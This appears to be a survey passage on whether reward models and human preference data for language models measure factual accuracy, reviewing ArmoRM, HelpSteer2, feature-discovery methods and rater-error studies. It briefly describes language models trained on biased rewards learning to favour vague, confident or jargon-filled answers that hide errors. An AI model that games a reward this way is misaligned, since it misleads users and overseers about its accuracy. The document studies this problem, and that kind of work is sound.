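They started from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that was already a direct reward model, and froze it. They then fitted a linear layer that reads 19 scores from its encoding, using ratings from eight datasets. Most of these scores turned out to rise with length, so the next step subtracts some of the predicted verbosity from each one:

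r′_i = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity.

The team set each λ_i so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Finally, a small network called a gate reads the prompt x, without the answer, and outputs 19 weights g_i(x) that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

R(x, y) = g_1(x) r′_1(x, y) + … + g_19(x) r′_19(x, y).

The gate learns from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(β(R_chosen − R_rejected)), where β is a learned scale. The weight on correctness therefore still comes from people's choices. If the raters favored charming answers to history questions, the gate can learn to give correctness little weight on those questions.

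Where thorough answers tend to be the accurate ones, the length correction can rank a partly wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose λ is 0.4 for correctness. A long, correct answer that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.8 for verbosity drops to 0.58, while a short, partly wrong answer that scores 0.7 and 0.2 drops only to 0.62. These numbers are invented, but an expert community that values long answers should check the correction on its own data.

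ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for a plain Bradley-Terry model of the same size. One of the two largest gains, from 86.4 to 97.3, was in the reasoning category, which compares right and wrong answers to maths and code problems. Some of that gain may come from the gate's training data, which included 80,000 pairs from a project in which people had marked the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. The paper includes no test that separates the effect of those pairs from the effect of the list of attributes.

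### Who decided what was correct

ArmoRM has separate scores for correctness and truthfulness because the labels came from different judges. The correctness labels come from *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which about 200 US-based contractors rated answers, with one rater per answer. The truthfulness labels come from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. ArmoRM also has five scores for code, covering complexity, style, explanation, readability and instruction-following, but none for whether the code works.

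Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected the GPT-4 labels on about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored the four answers together, each from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written description of each score and gave a reason for each score it assigned. An answer counts as truthful if it is consistent with the prompt, real-world knowledge and itself, and as honest if it expresses uncertainty where it should.

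UltraFeedback's own reward model, UltraRM, learned from the average of the four scores. If one answer scores two points lower than another on truthfulness but one point higher on each of the other three, its average is therefore a quarter of a point higher.

To check GPT-4's judgment, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33% because ties counted as a third option. The students agreed with one another about as often. On reasoning tasks, GPT-4's verdicts diverged from the students', so the team asked an expert to work out the right answers. The shares of wins, ties and losses based on the expert's answers closely matched the students' shares and were further from GPT-4's. These totals don't show who was right on any particular question, but they are a reason not to treat GPT-4's truthfulness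 scores as verified facts. A stronger judge would catch more errors, but its labels would still be limited by its knowledge.

Human labels have the same limit, and filtering them for agreement can make it worse. When HelpSteer2's first three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, the team added two more raters and kept the three ratings that agreed best. If one of the first three were a pharmacist who gave 0 to the reassuring answer about simvastatin and grapefruit juice, and the other four raters gave it 4, the filter would discard the only informed rating and the final label would be 4. This filtering, along with clearer instructions and other quality checks, helped raise agreement on correctness from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

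### Does the score measure correctness?

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.943 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, and 0.06 with verbosity. In the original HelpSteer, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.853.

Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, so how helpful an answer was depended on its factual accuracy. That is plausible, but two other changes could have the same effect. Averaging three raters' scores reduces the noise that weakens a correlation. The prompts also changed. The original prompts often included a document to summarise or answer questions about, so raters could check claims against the text. The newer prompts are mostly short, conversational requests, for which raters depend more on their own knowledge. Raters who can't check a claim may judge correctness by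 how good the answer seems overall.

The agreement figures allow a rough test. If a rater's errors on helpfulness were unrelated to the same rater's errors on correctness, those errors would pull the correlation down:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of helpfulness × reliability of correctness).

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that isn't noise. If one rater's reliability equals HelpSteer2's final agreement of 0.79, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.92. The observed correlation between helpfulness and correctness could then be at most 0.92, even if they were exactly the same quality, but the reported correlation is 0.943. *Poolwise* (2026) estimates the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at only 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, which would lower the maximum correlation to about 0.83.

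Errors in the correctness and helpfulness ratings are probably linked. A good overall impression may raise both ratings, which fits an experiment in which raters marked unrelated errors in answers they disliked. Or a rater who misses a mistake may sincerely consider the answer both correct and helpful. In either case, the correctness rating contains the same error as the helpfulness rating and doesn't correct it.

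Correlated ratings can still contain separate information. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied people's ratings of AI models on seven attributes. The ratings were strongly correlated, so the researchers subtracted the average of all seven, which they call "common perceived quality". In the remaining differences, they found that people who gave an attribute high priority tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on that attribute. A designer could likewise subtract the general impression from correctness ratings, but the remainder would still measure perceived correctness.

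### Why correlated attributes blur the weights

Suppose a designer uses linear regression to estimate how much correctness and helpfulness each contribute to an overall preference. If the two attributes have correlation r, the variance of each estimated weight is

variance = σ² / (n × s² × (1 − r²)),

where σ² is the noise in the preferences, n is the number of answers and s² is the variance of the attribute. Only the part of correctness that helpfulness doesn't predict can reveal its separate weight, and that part is a share 1 − r² of the total.

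At r = 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The variance of each weight is therefore 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3, times what it would be if the attributes were uncorrelated, and the margin of error is about 2.3 times as wide. Recovering the lost precision takes about 5.3 times as many answers. At HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.943, the variance is about 9 times as large.

This is a milder form of the toy case in which accuracy and warmth always varied together. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is split between them. If both attributes are scaled so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for helpfulness predict almost the same preferences on ordinary answers as weights of 0.2 and 0.8. But when one answer is at +1 for correctness and −1 for helpfulness and the other is at −1 and +1, the first set of weights predicts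 that raters will choose the more correct answer 77% of the time, and the second predicts 23%. At a correlation of 0.9, if the ratings follow a bell curve, only about one answer in 250,000 has a correctness score at least two standard deviations above its helpfulness score. Because answers that would distinguish the two sets of weights are so rare, collecting them deliberately is better than collecting more data of every kind.

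HelpSteer2's published weights may show this effect. HelpSteer2 searched for the weights on all five attributes that worked best on RewardBench, once for a 70-billion-parameter reward model and once for a 340-billion-parameter one. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so the table gives each weight as a multiple of the correctness weight.

| Attribute | 70 billion parameters | 340 billion parameters |
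|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Helpfulness | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Coherence | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Complexity | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | −0.50 | −0.45 |

The weight on helpfulness halves, while the other weights barely change. (The larger model's helpfulness weight is apparently 0.3, printed in the paper as "0, 3".) The two models' different base networks could explain the change, but we would also expect it if the search could hardly distinguish helpfulness from correctness.

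The team trained a language model to maximise the goodness score, which gave correctness the largest weight. The model nevertheless became less truthful as measured by TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where its result fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The team suspects that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format they used for the test. A different training method, which used pairs chosen by helpfulness alone, raised the result to 0.63.

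### What the extra scores are good for

In 2025 the same NVIDIA group published a direct test of whether separate attributes improve a reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained one model on all five ratings and another on helpfulness alone, starting from the same network. The first scored 92.4 on RewardBench and the second 93.0. They also released 7,118 preference pairs for the same prompts, with written reasons and a strength m from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Multiplying the usual loss by m makes clear preferences count for more:

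loss = −m × log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)).

They first trained their best model to predict helpfulness, then trained it on these pairs with this loss. It reached 94.1 after a further adjustment. The model outputs a single score, with no separate output for correctness.

Customer surveys show a similar pattern. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between customers' overall ratings and their ratings of the outcome. The component ratings didn't improve predictions of the overall rating, but they helped explain what drove it.

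The best argument for keeping a correctness score is that it helps designers find out why a reward model preferred a wrong answer, which a direct reward model's single score can't do. If the predicted correctness is high, the model failed to detect the error, and the designers need better labels or a stronger network. If it is low, the model detected the error but other attributes outweighed it, and the designers can change the weights.

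Ratings can also be compared across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed zero. A predicted correctness of 2 is meant to indicate the same quality for every prompt, so a designer can withhold any answer that scores below 3. Designers can also easily change how the attributes are combined. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) blends pairs of ArmoRM's 19 scores into different training goals, and *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's five attributes as targets that a user can set. This approach needs only one group of raters and one model, so it is cheaper than running a fact-checker alongside the reward model.

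### The models that came next

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one network to output an overall preference score and separate attribute scores, so that training on each kind of data improves the other kind of score. Its theory assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference. This is usually true, but correctness doesn't follow the pattern when people like an answer despite its errors.

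*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) replaces the fixed list of attributes with uncorrelated components of preference extracted from the data, then fits weights to them. This removes the overlap that makes the weights hard to interpret, but the components are unlabeled, and none is guaranteed to represent correctness. NVIDIA's later HelpSteer3 still uses human judgments but adds specialist raters.

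Other successors score answers against written rubrics, as the R3 models do, or combine several reward models. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ArmoRM as one of three components. ArmoRM alone predicted 54.6% of human choices on LM-Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, against 60.4% for Skywork-V2, a newer direct reward model of the same size. After training on LM-Arena data, the combination reached 68.0%, compared with 66.3% for Skywork-V2 with similar training. These figures measure agreement with users' preferences, so they don't show which model judges accuracy best.

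### When a rating is enough

A correctness rating can be enough if raters can check the claims and the score only has to rank ordinary answers. Raters can check claims when, for example, they compare a summary with its source or judge answers in their own field. It also helps if the data include many answers that are correct but unappealing, or appealing but wrong.

Correctness needs a check separate from the ratings when raters can't see the errors, when one wrong answer could do serious harm, or when developers will heavily optimize a language model for the score. Developers can check code by running it and factual claims by comparing them with sources, which some now automate and use as a reward. To find out whether raters are missing errors, designers can ask specialists to recheck a few hundred answers for false claims without seeing the existing ratings. If many of the wrong answers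 were rated 3 or 4 for correctness, designers shouldn't rely on the ratings alone.

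## Finding out what existing preference data rewards

Designers of reward models for expert communities often start from preference pairs that other people collected. The labels show which answer won but not why. A designer can test for attributes they already suspect matter, as PrefPalette does with its fixed list of social traits, but will miss any attribute not on the list. Several recent methods instead look for recurring differences between the answers in each pair.

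### What a dataset can measure and what its raters express

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the ways the two answers in a pair tend to differ, and expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer raters chose.

A dataset fails the contrast condition for representing accuracy if the answers in its pairs don't differ in accuracy, and it then needs new answers. If the answers do differ but raters missed the difference, the dataset fails the labels condition and needs new labels.

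The way designers generate answers largely determines what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values with a chatbot. PRISM drew its answers from 21 different language models, and Movva and colleagues found that the answers differed mostly in tone, style and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment or social justice.

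Neither method selects for differences in accuracy. Models of unequal strength will probably produce some pairs in which only one answer is right, but a single model writing four answers is likely to repeat its mistakes. A designer can check whether the answers in each pair differ in accuracy before paying for any labels.

### From answer pairs to named features

The method begins by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For answers A and B, it subtracts one list from the other:

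e_Δ = e_A − e_B.

Adding the prompt didn't consistently improve predictions, perhaps because answers usually reveal what the question was.

The individual numbers in e_Δ mean nothing to a reader. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild e_Δ from a handful of features. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. Roughly,

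e_Δ ≈ z_1 d_1 + … + z_32 d_32,

where d_j is a direction in the space of embeddings and z_j is how far the two answers differ along it. A positive z_j means that A has more of feature j, a negative one means that B does, and zero means that the feature doesn't distinguish them.

To name a feature, the team shows GPT-5 five pairs with large values of z_j and asks how the two answers differ. A smaller model then judges which answer better fits the description in each of 300 other pairs. If its judgments don't correlate reliably with z_j, the team drops the feature. The steps so far describe measurable preferences without using the labels.

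The labels come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(raters prefer A) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γ ℓ),

where ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit just because longer answers tend to have it. The team reports each result as a change in win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does. A change of +19 points therefore means that, at equal length, the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time. These are correlations, but a reward model can learn from a feature whether or not it caused the raters' choices.

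Averaged over five datasets, 32 features give 67% of the improvement over guessing that a fully trained reward model achieves in predicting raters' choices. Improvement is measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random pair that response A won above a random pair that response B won. The features give 93% of the improvement on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, so most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF lies outside the named features. Some of that could be accuracy, but these features can't be used to check.

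### What seven datasets reward

The table lists the strongest effects Movva and colleagues found in each dataset, along with the features closest to accuracy. The numbers are percentage-point changes in win rate.

| Dataset | Strongest effects | Closest to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request −31; cautious, noncommittal framing −21 | Claims it can produce images −3 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists −48; direct, practical answer +36 | Says the answer depends on circumstances +1 |
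| HH-RLHF | Hedges or deflects −14; goes along with violent or illegal requests −14 | Includes specific, actionable details +6 |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences +44; answers only "yes" −32 | Expresses uncertainty −10; asserts definitive opinions −8 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice +31; long explanation or anecdote +29 | Gives a definitive answer +8; leaves out measurements, exact data and links +7 |
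| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request −34; advises on getting away with wrongdoing −30 | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging +9 |
| Tulu 3 | Fluent language +43; substantive, relevant answer +41 | Asks for clarification when information is missing +4 |

The seven datasets yielded 160 named features, 98 of which reliably predicted the labels. None of them measures accuracy. The closest are outward signs of it, such as specificity, confidence and hedging, which a false answer can show as easily as a true one.

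These signs are also inconsistent across datasets. A definitive answer gains 8 points on Reddit, but asserting definitive opinions loses 8 on PRISM, where many conversations were about contested subjects such as abortion and religion. Expressing uncertainty lowers a response's score by 10 points on PRISM, and hedging or deflecting lowers it by 14 on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all uncertainty, though raters may only have wanted an answer where one was possible. When a physician asks a question on which the evidence is unsettled, the accurate answer is an uncertain one, and such answers tend to score lower in this data.

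The feature closest to a factual claim is a chatbot saying that it can generate images rather than that it can't. This claim is false for a chatbot that only writes text but true for one connected to an image generator, so even this feature doesn't establish whether a statement is true. Raters on LMArena penalised the claim by only 3 points. That effect probably isn't distinguishable from zero, since 11 of the dataset's 22 features had larger effects and only 7 passed the significance test.

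Some effects come from the prompts. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The team read the pairs and found answers that brought up the environment in reply to requests for help with a website or a formal outfit. The raters apparently rejected these answers because the topic was irrelevant, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

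Averages can also hide a minority's preferences. The preference for lists over prose was the strongest effect in Community Alignment and also the one on which raters differed most. The team estimated that 18% of raters leaned towards prose, and the preference varied with education. Historians who want connected argument may belong to that minority, and a model trained on everyone's labels would favour lists instead.

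Designers can act on such findings. LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often choosing a toxic answer instead. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its score on RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% with no detectable loss elsewhere. Correcting labels for accuracy is harder because someone first has to establish which answers are wrong.

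### Why accuracy doesn't appear among the features

This is partly because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, before the analysis, though they kept ambiguous cases. Their results therefore don't show that raters ignore correctness where it is easiest to judge.

Keeping those questions would probably not have been enough. The autoencoder learns whichever features best rebuild the difference between two embeddings, so it favours differences that change the embedding a lot, such as turning a paragraph into a bulleted list. Changing "1417" to "1418" in an answer about the Council of Constance probably changes the embedding very little, and with four active features per pair, the network is unlikely to use one for it.

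A feature for truth would also need a single direction in the embedding space that leads from false answers to true ones on every subject. In the Constance example the later date is right, but in the next pair it may be the earlier one. An embedding may contain some of its model's factual information, but nothing in this procedure favours that information over tone or format. Even if the autoencoder did isolate it, the model that names features would have to detect that five answers on unrelated subjects all contained errors.

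### Extracting written principles

Alternatively, a language model can read the pairs directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. It starts from the judgments and searches for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those judgments as possible.

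Their algorithm shows the model one labeled pair at a time and prompts it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each pair, the model then uses each remaining principle to vote for one answer, or marks the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm ranks principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the best.

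Unlike an embedding feature, a principle can refer explicitly to truth. Findeis and colleagues tested extracted principles on 30 artificial pairs built from three rules, including one that preferred truthful answers to factually incorrect ones. They also reversed all the labels, so that false, useless and impolite answers were preferred. GPT-3.5 reproduced the reversed labels much better with the extracted principles than without them, and the principles often closely matched the rules behind the data. But the other two rules also contributed to the agreement with the labels, and the test can work for truth only if the model can identify the false answers.

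The method needs few examples on real data. GPT-4o extracted principles from 65 pairs of human judgments with the labels reversed, and these principles raised its agreement with unseen reversed labels from 27% to 66%. Principles extracted from the original labels did not improve its agreement with those labels, because its judgments already matched most of the raters'.

A principle about accuracy is hard to interpret when the raters and the language model share the same tastes. Suppose raters on a history forum choose the longer answer, and the language model also rates longer answers as better researched. The principle "select the more accurate answer" will then reproduce the labels well, even if the longer answers contain more errors. That match shows that the raters' choices agree with the model's ratings of accuracy, but specialists would still have to check whether those ratings are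 right.

The algorithm can also miss a real preference for accuracy because, by default, it drops any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. If 60 of 1,000 pairs contain one correct answer and one wrong one, a principle about truth applies to only 6% of the pairs and is dropped, even if raters chose the correct answer all 60 times. A designer who wants to detect a preference for accuracy should lower the threshold.

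Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's ten strongest results per dataset. When tested together, 43 of their 50 features reliably predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 written principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as directly answering the question with specifics, and did not capture the preference for unsafe answers in the LMArena dataset. The researchers invented one of the methods, so their comparison may favor it. Each method found preferences that the other missed, so a designer can reasonably use both.

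Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, find dimensions without labels. They have a language model give reasons for choosing each of two options, then condense the reasons into named dimensions. For answers written by language models, 15 such dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between embeddings, compared with 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines.

### Academic and legal advice on Reddit

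Specialist forums might give clearer evidence about accuracy. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the sparse autoencoder method to 10,418 pairs of comments from the Reddit communities r/askacademia and r/legaladvice, and compared users' votes with the choices of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model.

Many of the features from r/askacademia measured length and formality. Users tended to prefer shorter, more casual comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. On r/legaladvice, GPT-5.1 was about 16 points more favourable than users to comments that clarified facts or explained formal procedures instead of suggesting surveillance equipment or a lawsuit. Users rated automated comments that linked to outside resources highly, but GPT-5.1 marked them down.

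These contrasts may be unreliable because GPT-5.1 agreed with the users on only about 30% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The cause could be real disagreement or a reversed label somewhere in the data. A reversed label would also reverse the reported tastes of one side. Before relying on the contrasts, it would help to read some pairs and check that the winning comment has more votes.

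Even if the directions are right, they describe how advice sounds and how cautious it is. Whether a tenant can withhold rent depends on local law, and none of the reported features measures whether a comment states that law correctly. For a similar reason, Wedgwood and colleagues excluded prompts with objectively correct answers from their main analysis of 27,734 pairs from other sources. They reasoned that correctness would dominate those choices and is "unlikely to be analyzable by concept extraction techniques".

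They also found a trade-off between predicting preferences and explaining them. Features trained to predict GPT-5.1's choices reached an AUC of 0.81, but people could interpret at most 6 of the 32. The sparse autoencoder's features reached only 0.61, but people could interpret 18 of them. A list of interpretable features can therefore leave out much of what drives a judge's choices.

### What people say they value and what they reward

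Asking raters what they care about seems simpler than inferring it from their choices. PRISM allows a comparison of the two methods, because its participants rated how important various attributes of an AI's answers were to them before rating actual answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reanalysed data from 1,396 of these participants, covering 29,347 answers.

Participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at an average of 88.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, just below helpfulness (89.6) and far above reflecting their own values (54.2). They then saw up to four answers to the same prompt and rated each from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers within each conversation, so that neither the question nor a rater's generosity could explain the differences. They also controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

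With the other measured features held constant, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher. More lists and headings added 1.93 points, and more refusal wording or disclaimers subtracted 2.14. The survey hadn't asked about any of these features. For the seven attributes it did ask about, the researchers built proxies that a program can compute from the text. Among these, relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points and coherence 1.58, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

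As groups, the unlisted features predicted ratings at least as well as the proxies. Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. This rose to 22.6% with the proxies added, 23.1% with the unlisted features added instead, and 25.6% with both. The comparison doesn't hold for every feature, since relevance mattered more than lists or refusal wording.

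The proxy for "factual and informative" is the number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words, excluding the first word of each sentence. "It ended in 1417" and "It ended in 1418" therefore score the same, and a fabricated answer full of names and dates scores higher than a careful one without them. Because the proxy doesn't measure accuracy, the results don't establish that people claim to value facts but reward length.

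The researchers caution that most of their proxies correspond only weakly to what people perceive. After each conversation, participants judged how factual their top-rated answer was. The factuality proxy had almost no association with that judgment (0.01 on a standardised scale), while length had a clearer one (0.09). People may therefore have rewarded answers that seemed factual, and taken length as one sign of factuality. The researchers recommend independent annotation to measure how well the proxies capture factual correctness.

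Asking raters for their reasons has a similar weakness. The reasons participants gave for a choice matched their perception of the answer much more closely than its measurable features. If a rater says "I chose it because it was accurate", the designer learns only that it seemed accurate. Concrete requests were more informative about style. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings.

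### How an imbalance in the data becomes a bias in the model

A small bias in the labels can have a large effect on a reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, for example as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

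The Bradley-Terry model turns a 54.4% preference into a score gap of ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly this gap would score the jargon-filled answer slightly higher whenever two answers were otherwise equal. Picking the higher-scoring answer would then select jargon in every such pair, even though people preferred it only 54.4% of the time. A language model trained on the score would also be consistently rewarded for adding jargon.

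To see what models do, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each of the five traits, three people compared 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided each one. They then scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

On average, the traits had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a moderate positive one with a strong reward model's (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. A vague claim is harder to prove wrong, which the team suggests may be why raters accept it. Training a language model with a reward model that favours vague answers can therefore make its errors harder to detect.

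An imbalance in the data can reflect a real preference. Structure had the larger of the two imbalances, yet reward models and people agreed more closely on structure than on any other trait, because people also preferred structured answers in the controlled pairs. A designer needs to compare a model's preferences with people's on such pairs to tell whether the model has learned a real preference or exaggerated an accidental one.

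Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair adds new training pairs. They take a pair in which neither answer shows the unwanted trait, have GPT-4o add the trait to the losing answer, and keep the original winner as the winner. After further training, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

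Those increases are a side effect of the method. The added trait always appears in the losing response, so training keeps lowering its weight, even when the model's preference for it was already no stronger than people's. A more important limit for an expert community is that the repair trains the model to stop rewarding jargon but still labels the original winner as better, even if it contains a false claim.

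### An audit for an expert community

A designer who has inherited a dataset can combine these methods into an audit.

1. Separate the prompts that have checkable answers from the rest, and keep both sets. Removing the checkable ones, as the published analyses did, removes the best evidence about accuracy.
2. Ignore the labels at first. Extract features from the pairs, then read examples with high, middling and near-zero values, because a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to.
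3. Regress the labels on the features, with and without a control for length. Look for large effects that the community would reject, and for penalties on uncertainty.
4. Draw a random sample of checkable pairs and have specialists mark errors in both answers without seeing the labels. Count the pairs in which only one answer has an error that matters.
5. In those pairs, work out how often raters chose the correct answer, separately for pairs where style favours it and pairs where style favours the wrong one.

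Suppose specialists check 400 pairs from a history forum and find 60 in which exactly one answer is wrong. The results, which are invented, look like this:

| | Pairs | Raters chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Correct answer is shorter | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All | 60 | 36 (60%) |

Judging by the total, raters seem to value accuracy somewhat. To separate accuracy from length, let a and b be the Bradley-Terry score advantages of being correct and of being longer. The two rows give a + b = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 and a − b = ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85, so a = 0.13 and b = 0.97. These raters would choose the correct answer only about 53% of the time if both answers were the same length. They would choose the longer answer about 73% of the time if both were equally correct, so a reward model trained on their labels would learn mostly about length.

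Sixty pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. With only 20 pairs in the second row, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If 15% of pairs contain exactly one wrong answer, as here, specialists would need to check about 1,300 pairs to find 200 such pairs. A language model can save them time by shortlisting likely errors, as long as they also check a random sample of the pairs it left out.

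The specialists' check is the one step that software reading only the answers can't replace, because whether a claim is true depends on facts outside the answer as well as on its wording. If an answer correctly states a treatment guideline and the guideline changes the following year, the answer becomes wrong, but its embedding, features and old labels stay the same.

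## Deciding who can judge accuracy

Having specialists check every answer is expensive, and many prompts don't need it. Anyone can see that a packing list for a beach holiday leaves out swimwear, but few people can tell when a drug warning is wrong. A designer therefore has to know, for each kind of prompt, how often the available raters notice an error and which answer they choose when they miss it.

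### When a vote carries information about accuracy

Consider a constructed example, with invented figures. One answer is wrong and confident, and the other is right and hedged. Raters who spot the error always choose the right answer. The others choose the confident answer 70% of the time. If d is the share of raters who spot the error, the wrong answer's share of the vote is

(1 − d) × 0.7.

Suppose 70% of the raters who miss an error choose the confident wrong answer, and none of the raters who spot it do. If 60% of raters spot the error, the wrong answer gets 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the votes. If only 20% spot it, the wrong answer gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% and wins. The vote is tied when the share of raters who spot the error is 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 29%. This threshold rises if the confident tone persuades more of the raters who miss the error. If it persuaded 90% of them, 44% of all raters would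 have to spot the error to produce a tie.

Designers often respond to unreliable labels by collecting more votes per pair. This table gives the chance that the majority chooses the wrong answer.

| Raters per pair | 60% spot the error | 20% spot the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 56% |
| 5 | 14% | 61% |
| 25 | 1% | 73% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 89% |

In the second case, adding raters of the same kind makes the wrong label more certain.

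Even these votes contain some information about accuracy. Suppose the confident answer is right and the hedged answer is wrong. If 20% of raters spot the error, the confident answer gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% of the votes, compared with 56% when it is wrong and the hedged answer is right. In Bradley-Terry terms, being right adds 0.46 to an answer's score and being confident adds 0.70. A reward model that can detect the errors would learn to give accuracy some weight, but it would still rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one. If 60% of raters spot the error, being right adds 1.47 and being confident adds 0.52, so the model would rank the right answer higher. If nobody spots the error, the confident answer gets 70% of the votes whether it is right or wrong, so the votes contain no information about accuracy.

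### What crowdworkers miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much factual errors affect people's overall scores. They collected 900 texts, most written by four language models asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error: harmful content, poor fluency, exceeding a chatbot's scope (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

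The team then predicted the quality scores from the marked errors with Lasso, a linear regression that sets weak weights to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The other four types each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so their zero weights don't show that people tolerate harmful content.

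The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters didn't care about them or didn't notice them. It could also be partly an artefact, because noise in a predictor shrinks its weight in a regression, and crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

Raters can misjudge accuracy even when asked directly about errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. This made the answer irrelevant without making its claims false, and raters had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the swapped answers. The team suspects that a bad first impression led raters to find other faults.

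In a second experiment, the team varied the models' tone by giving them hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They collected 1,500 outputs across these and other settings, and crowdworkers again marked the errors. Because tone might change how many errors a model actually makes, the team also annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

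| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

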